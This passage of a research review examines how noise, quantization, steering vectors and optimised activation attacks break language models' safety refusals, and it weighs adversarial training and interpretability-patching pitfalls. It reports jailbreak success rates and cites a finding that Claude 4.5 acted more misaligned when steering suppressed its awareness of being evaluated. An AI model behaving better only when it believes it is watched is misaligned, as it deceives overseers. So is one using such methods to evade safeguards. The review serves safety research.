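| Upper middle | 15.9 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Highest | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

At the two lower levels, the three scores are similar. At the highest level, they range from 23% to 63%, and the HarmBench score has started to fall. The most likely reason is that many answers contained no refusal but were too damaged to carry out the request. Reporting only the last column would therefore overstate the harm.

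Noise roughly doubled harmful compliance even by the HarmBench score, so the effect is real. But the noisy model also got worse at everything else, which makes noise weak evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. Rounding the weights to 4 bits is better evidence, because it raised the HarmBench score to 21.0% while accuracy fell only to 65.3%.

### Training on text alone

One explanation for these failures is that safety training used only text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* notes that a model learns to refuse from a finite set of examples, while the number of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. Gu and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes what a model writes and changes its internal representations little. As evidence, they report that chat models and versions of them without safety training behave very differently on plain harmful requests, but much more alike when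 noise disturbs their activations.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because models also learned grammar and general knowledge from text alone, and those survive disturbances that break refusal. The difference may be the amount of training, since pretraining covers trillions of tokens and safety training is a comparatively short stage at the end. Shahani and Scheutz tested whether more fine-tuning makes a model more resistant to noise by training Gemma 2B on mathematics problems for different lengths of time and with different numbers of examples. All the versions dropped to similar scores under strong noise. If refusal responds the same way, longer training on text would not protect it, but Shahani and Scheutz did not vary the amount of safety training.

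### Refusal as a thin margin

Another explanation is that refusal depends on very few directions in activation space. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single direction stops chat models from refusing. A random vector would then stop a model from refusing whenever it pushed against that direction.

Korznikov and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea and rejected it. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 SAE directions, many of them for harmless concepts, and the most harmful directions had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. A direction that broke refusal on one kind of request was only slightly more likely than average to break it on another, which would be odd if refusal depended on the same mechanism for all requests.

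The paper's own figures still suggest that some SAE directions break refusal much more often than others, even though these directions don't line up with the refusal direction. Of the 1,000 directions, 817 broke refusal on at least one of the 100 requests, and the most disruptive broke it on 35. The average rate was 4.6%. If all the directions were equally disruptive and their successes were independent, about 99% of them (1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰) would have succeeded at least once, and none would have come near 35. Differences in difficulty between requests would only raise the 99%.

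A vector can also weaken refusal without pointing against it. If the vector is long enough, normalisation shrinks the original activation, including any refusal signal, and later layers may then compute refusal from a weaker signal with a lot of interference.

Random perturbations could produce small but varied failure rates if some requests start closer to the refusal threshold than others. Suppose the model refuses when a score is above zero, and random vectors change that score by normally distributed amounts with mean zero. The model would then answer 0.1% of the time when a request's score starts three standard deviations above zero, 2.3% at two, and about 14% at 1.1. Llama's actual rates ranged from 0.1% to 13% across categories of request. The match does not prove that refusal works this way, but it shows that uneven margins would be enough to produce these rates.

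Ordinary steering vectors seem to reduce the safety margin more systematically. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors learned from harmless data, such as those that make a model follow a format, moved the model's representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones and made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), one trait vector raised harmful compliance in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%. These vectors carry meaning, so their effect cannot be attributed only to moving activations out of their typical region.

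### What extra freedom adds

An optimiser may also succeed simply because it has more numbers to adjust. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this with models of 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. He changed the vectors at the first few positions of a text and searched for changes that made the model continue with an exact sequence of words. The longest sequence he could force grew in proportion to the number of positions he controlled:

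t = κ · a

Here a is the number of positions, t is the number of output tokens, and κ is a constant for each model. In some models, a single position was enough to determine about 100 output tokens.

Swapping tokens gave far less control over the output than changing a vector. In a model with 70 million weights, fixing one output token took about 8 input tokens but only 1/24 of the vector at one position, so the vector gave about 192 times as much control as a token. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192 bits, about 525 times the 15.6 bits needed to choose one token from 50,000. Per bit, the two kinds of input therefore differ in control by less than a factor of three. Fort thinks the model probably does not use all 16 bits and puts the gap within a factor of two. This suggests that continuous inputs give more control because there are more of them to choose from, rather than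 because they are especially confusing to the model.

Switching a model from refusing to complying takes much less control than making it produce an exact sequence of words. Adjusting one vector already gave more control than this required, which would explain why Schwinn and colleagues gained little from adjusting more vectors in most models and sometimes did worse.

Gu and colleagues tested random and optimised disturbances on the same models, which gives the cleanest estimate of how much the search adds. At the worst layer, choosing the disturbance by gradient instead of at random raised compliance from 45% to 74% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 41% to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. Freedom to search best explains why optimised attacks succeed almost every time, but it cannot explain why random disturbances also cause failures. Those failures more plausibly come from a thin margin between refusing and complying,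 which training on text did little to widen.

### Adversarial training on continuous inputs

If refusal fails because training never included such vectors, developers can include them. Adversarial training looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, trains the model to refuse in spite of it, and repeats. In simplified form, the weights θ are chosen to minimise

max L_refuse(θ, x + δ) + λ · L_useful(θ)

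where the maximum is over all disturbances δ no longer than ε. The vector x represents a harmful request, L_refuse is high when the model complies, L_useful is high when the model does badly on ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Adversarial training with text takes a lot of computation, because every training step needs a new search over words. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) search in embedding space instead, which they describe as orders of magnitude more efficient. The model also became more robust to text-based attacks. According to *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026), the search usually takes a few gradient steps and shortens the perturbation δ whenever it exceeds the limit. With ten search steps per update, this still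 requires about eleven times as many passes through the model as ordinary training.

The second term in the formula is meant to keep the model useful as it becomes safer. Training only on refusals would teach it to refuse too much, and Shahani and Scheutz cite earlier work in which larger sets of safety examples had this effect. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore mix in ordinary tasks, although they also propose a variant without them.

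*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) perturbs the residual stream instead of the input, again limiting the perturbation's length and including harmless examples in the training data. Gu and colleagues perturb only the layers where their attacks had succeeded most. They report better resistance with no loss of general ability, but they tested on held-out examples of the same attack, so the result does not show how the model would handle a different attack.

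Liu and colleagues' results help test whether training on disturbances matters or whether more safety training of any kind would do. They gave Llama 3 8B 100 further steps of ordinary safety training, then added a short stage that compares the loss at pairs of randomly shifted copies of the weights and moves the weights towards the better copy. At the lower middle noise level, noise raised the HarmBench score by 9.7 points in the original model, 8.7 points after the ordinary training and 6.7 after the extra stage. Ordinary training made the model safer overall but barely less sensitive to noise. The differences are small, and the extra stage disturbs weights rather than activations, but the results favour the view that it matters whether training covers disturbances.

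The extra stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and hardly changed the model's general scores. The ordinary training worsened them more, lowering average accuracy from 67.8% to 66.5% and raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4.

Adversarial training only covers perturbations up to a length ε, and Schwinn and colleagues did not limit the length of theirs. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that in models that normalise before each block, every possible output has input vectors that produce it, whatever the weights are. Training can make those vectors harder to find or push them further from ordinary text, but it cannot remove them while an attacker controls every input vector.

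## What off-manifold experiments show about ordinary prompts

Most chat model users can only send text, but much of the evidence about these models comes from researchers who change activations directly. When Arditi and colleagues stopped chat models from refusing by removing one direction from their activations, many took this as a sign that safety training is brittle. Interpretability researchers reason similarly when they change part of an activation, see the answer change, and conclude that the model normally uses that part to answer.

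This reasoning assumes that some ordinary text puts the model into the altered state, or into a state close enough to behave the same way, and that the later layers process the altered state by the mechanism they use on text. Mishra and colleagues dispute the first assumption, and research on swapping activations gives reasons to doubt the second.

### Whether text can imitate steering

Steering almost never produces an activation that exactly matches one from a prompt, so in practice it matters whether a prompt can produce an activation close enough to have the same effect.

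An experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests that a prompt cannot reproduce the activations that steering produces. They put up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request, using answers from the steered model. Then they ran the model without steering on the request and its steered answer, and compared its activations with the steered activations on the same words.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the two sets of activations were closest with no examples. If the examples worked the way steering does, the activations should have moved closer together as the examples took effect. The paper concludes that examples and steering break refusal by different means.

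The distances are weak evidence for that conclusion. With no examples, the two runs process the same words and differ only in steering. A long list of examples also changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation by 5 units, and the examples move it 4 units in the same direction and 12 units in perpendicular directions. The distance to the steered activation then rises from 5 to √(1² + 12²) ≈ 12, even though the examples move the activation 80% as far in the steering direction as steering does. Measuring how far the examples move activations along the steering vector would be a better test.

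The experiment also used only ten test requests and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. Asked for a program to hack into a secure network, the model, after 64 examples, offered a social media programme to promote a secure network.

In a smaller experiment, Mishra and colleagues put a steered answer in the prompt and told the model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. Copying extracts nothing new, so it isn't a useful attack, but it shows that a model can write the same text from different internal states. A prompt that fails to match steered activations may therefore still match steered behaviour.

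### A model that resists a prompt but not steering

Mishra and colleagues also compared a prompt-based attack with steering on 572 harmful requests. They tested seven models, including a version of Llama 3 8B trained to refuse even when its activations are perturbed. The table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase for four of the models.

| Model | No attack | Prompt-side attack | Steering |
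|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |

The adversarially trained model is the clearest case in which a model's response to steering did not predict its response to this prompt attack. This was only one attack, so a different prompt might succeed.

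Both attacks usually worked on the other six models, but this is weak evidence for the inference because steering succeeded at least 91% of the time on all seven. Its success rate therefore does little to predict which of them a prompt can break. The high success rates without any attack also suggest that the scoring rule counts many answers as successes when they do not carry out the request.

### Steering and examples as changes in belief

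Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering and examples change the same quantity, the model's belief in a concept such as a persona. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence, and examples add evidence. The log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are then

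log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the baseline without either. The constant a sets how strongly steering acts, and γ and α set how quickly the examples add up. When α is between 0 and 1, each additional example adds less than the one before.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds of a persona answer, because √36 = 6. It needs 16 at steering strength m = 1 and 4 at m = 2. With 16 examples, the probability of a persona answer is 12% without steering, 50% at m = 1 and 88% at m = 2. Near even odds, a small change in either the number of examples or the steering strength can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

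Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 example answers that fit a persona, then asked whether it would say a given statement. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. It also predicted the number of examples at which the model switched to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

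If the formula is right, successful steering shows that the model can produce a behaviour, while b and γ determine whether text can elicit it. With the constants above, a starting point of −6 takes 36 examples to overcome, and −60 takes 3,600. Safety training could therefore prevent practical prompts from eliciting a behaviour that a strong steering vector still produces. This might explain the adversarially trained Llama's behaviour, but Bigelow and colleagues did not test the formula on such a model.

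Mishra and colleagues object that steering and examples cannot be equivalent, because steering produces internal states that no list of examples can. But the formula predicts only the probability of an answer, and many internal states can give the same probability, so the objection does not refute it.

The good fit also does not establish that steering and examples change the same thing inside the model. The log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are the difference between two scores, and contributions to those scores add up regardless of what produced them, so two unrelated mechanisms could follow the same formula. Checking whether examples move activations along the steering vector by the predicted amount would also help test this.

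The formula also held only for steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for the nihilist personas. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that much stronger steering pushes activations outside the region where the formula applies. The evidence that steering acts like added examples therefore does not extend to the strong steering that ruins text. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

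### When changing activations is informative anyway

For a model with public weights, it hardly matters whether a prompt can imitate steering, because anyone can download the model and steer it. The relevant figure for the adversarially trained Llama is therefore 91%. For a model that users reach only through text, a figure like this would describe what its developer, or someone who stole the weights, could do. Mishra and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend reporting the two kinds of vulnerability separately.

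Changing activations or input vectors can also uncover knowledge that a few ordinary questions miss. Schwinn and colleagues recovered facts about the Harry Potter books that a model had been trained to forget by optimising its input vectors. Sampling many ordinary answers recovered nearly as much, and this separate test was needed to show that ordinary text could also reach the knowledge.

Mishra and colleagues write that, according to Anthropic, Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but gave more when steering suppressed its awareness of being evaluated, with 8% misaligned behaviour in one trial. They cite the system card for the earlier Claude 4 models, so the details may be wrong. This design has an advantage over steering a model away from refusal because it imitates a condition found in real use, a conversation that does not look like a test. But Korznikov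 and colleagues found that random vectors can also weaken refusal, so researchers would need to compare the change with the effect of random vectors of the same length before attributing it to evaluation awareness.

### Zeroing, averaging and resampling

Interpretability experiments often remove or replace part of a model's computation to find out what that part does. The simplest method is to set it to zero, but later layers may never receive a zero there on ordinary text. Setting four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero destroyed its predictions, while setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. Zeroing alone might have suggested that these values carry essential information about the text.

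Replacing part of an activation with its average can also produce a value that ordinary text does not. For example, if activations for the days of the week form a ring, their average lies in the empty middle. Resampling avoids this by copying the part from a run on another, randomly chosen text. The copied value does occur on real text, although it may never occur together with the rest of the activation.

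Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work that found backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another component.

### How a swap can activate a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a researcher can swap in values from a real text, get the expected answer, and still be wrong about the mechanism. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so the output is always x. The first hidden value has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

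Suppose the network runs on x = 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants it to behave as if x were 5. Replacing the third value with 5 works, as expected. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0) also works. The first two values sum to 1 in this run and 5 in a run on x = 5, so the swap adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The direction (1, 1, 0) does not carry x through the network, although the output suggests that it does. The first value contains information but does not affect the output, while the second affects the output but never varies on real inputs. The swap connects the two by setting the values to (3, 2, 1), which no input produces.

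Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, which can work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word. Earlier work had traced this behaviour to particular attention heads and found no significant role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient descent, to the block's 3,072 hidden neurons. They then swapped activations along that direction between sentences that name the two people in opposite orders. They did the same in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the heads' signal.

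The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that later computation ignores. The feed-forward block multiplies its 3,072 neuron activations by a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. In the residual stream, the researchers counted whatever the three most relevant heads ignore as disconnected. When they removed the disconnected part from each direction, the one in the residual stream kept its effect, but the one in the feed-forward block lost most of it. They also found a direction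 with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so a swap can succeed even if the block has learned nothing about the task.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in layers where swapping every neuron in the block had almost no effect. They argue that this explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that does not seem to store it.

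### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network works. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the swaps in feed-forward blocks changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so a swap in one component that removes about half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same.

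Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can discredit a good direction. They apply this check to the toy network's third hidden value, which does carry x, and the output falls from 5 to 1.8. But their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1, and a standard swap, which uses a vector of length 1, gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects the network's output, and the check reduces every candidate to it. The check therefore cannot separate good from misleading directions in the toy network, and the evidence that it is useful comes from GPT-2.

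The disagreement depends partly on what a researcher wants to know. A direction that works through a dormant pathway shows what the network can compute, and is misleading only as evidence of what the network computes when it processes text.

### Checks against real activations

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. In GPT-2's feed-forward block, the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and the whole block −8%, so the remaining directions must have an opposite effect of about −55%.

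The usual training objective favours such parts because it keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along a learned direction in the final activation moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the directions to reproduce the effect of a real replacement, and the learned directions came close to that effect across fourteen models.

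Grant and colleagues suggest other checks, such as projecting the altered activation onto the set of weighted averages of real activations and seeing whether the effect survives. In their toy network, the projection removes an effect that depended on a neuron that no real input of the intended class activates. It also removes a second effect that did not depend on that neuron, because the projection lands halfway between the two real activations of the intended class, and the network does not assign that midpoint to the class. Losing an effect after projection therefore suggests a dormant pathway but does not prove one.

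They also recommend checking which neurons the change activates and repeating the experiment in other contexts. In an extended version of the toy network, the altered activation gives the expected answer, A, in some contexts and an unrelated answer, C, in others. C appears because the change partly activates the pathway to C and the context provides the remaining activation. Testing every context is impossible, so this check can reveal a hidden effect but cannot rule one out.

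Researchers can also add a penalty to the search, as Grant and colleagues did with DAS, to keep altered activations close to real ones with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions whose altered activations stayed closer to natural ones also worked better on held-out classes. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not remove it. Consistent with this, some of the pathways Liu and Chen planted became active very close to natural activations.
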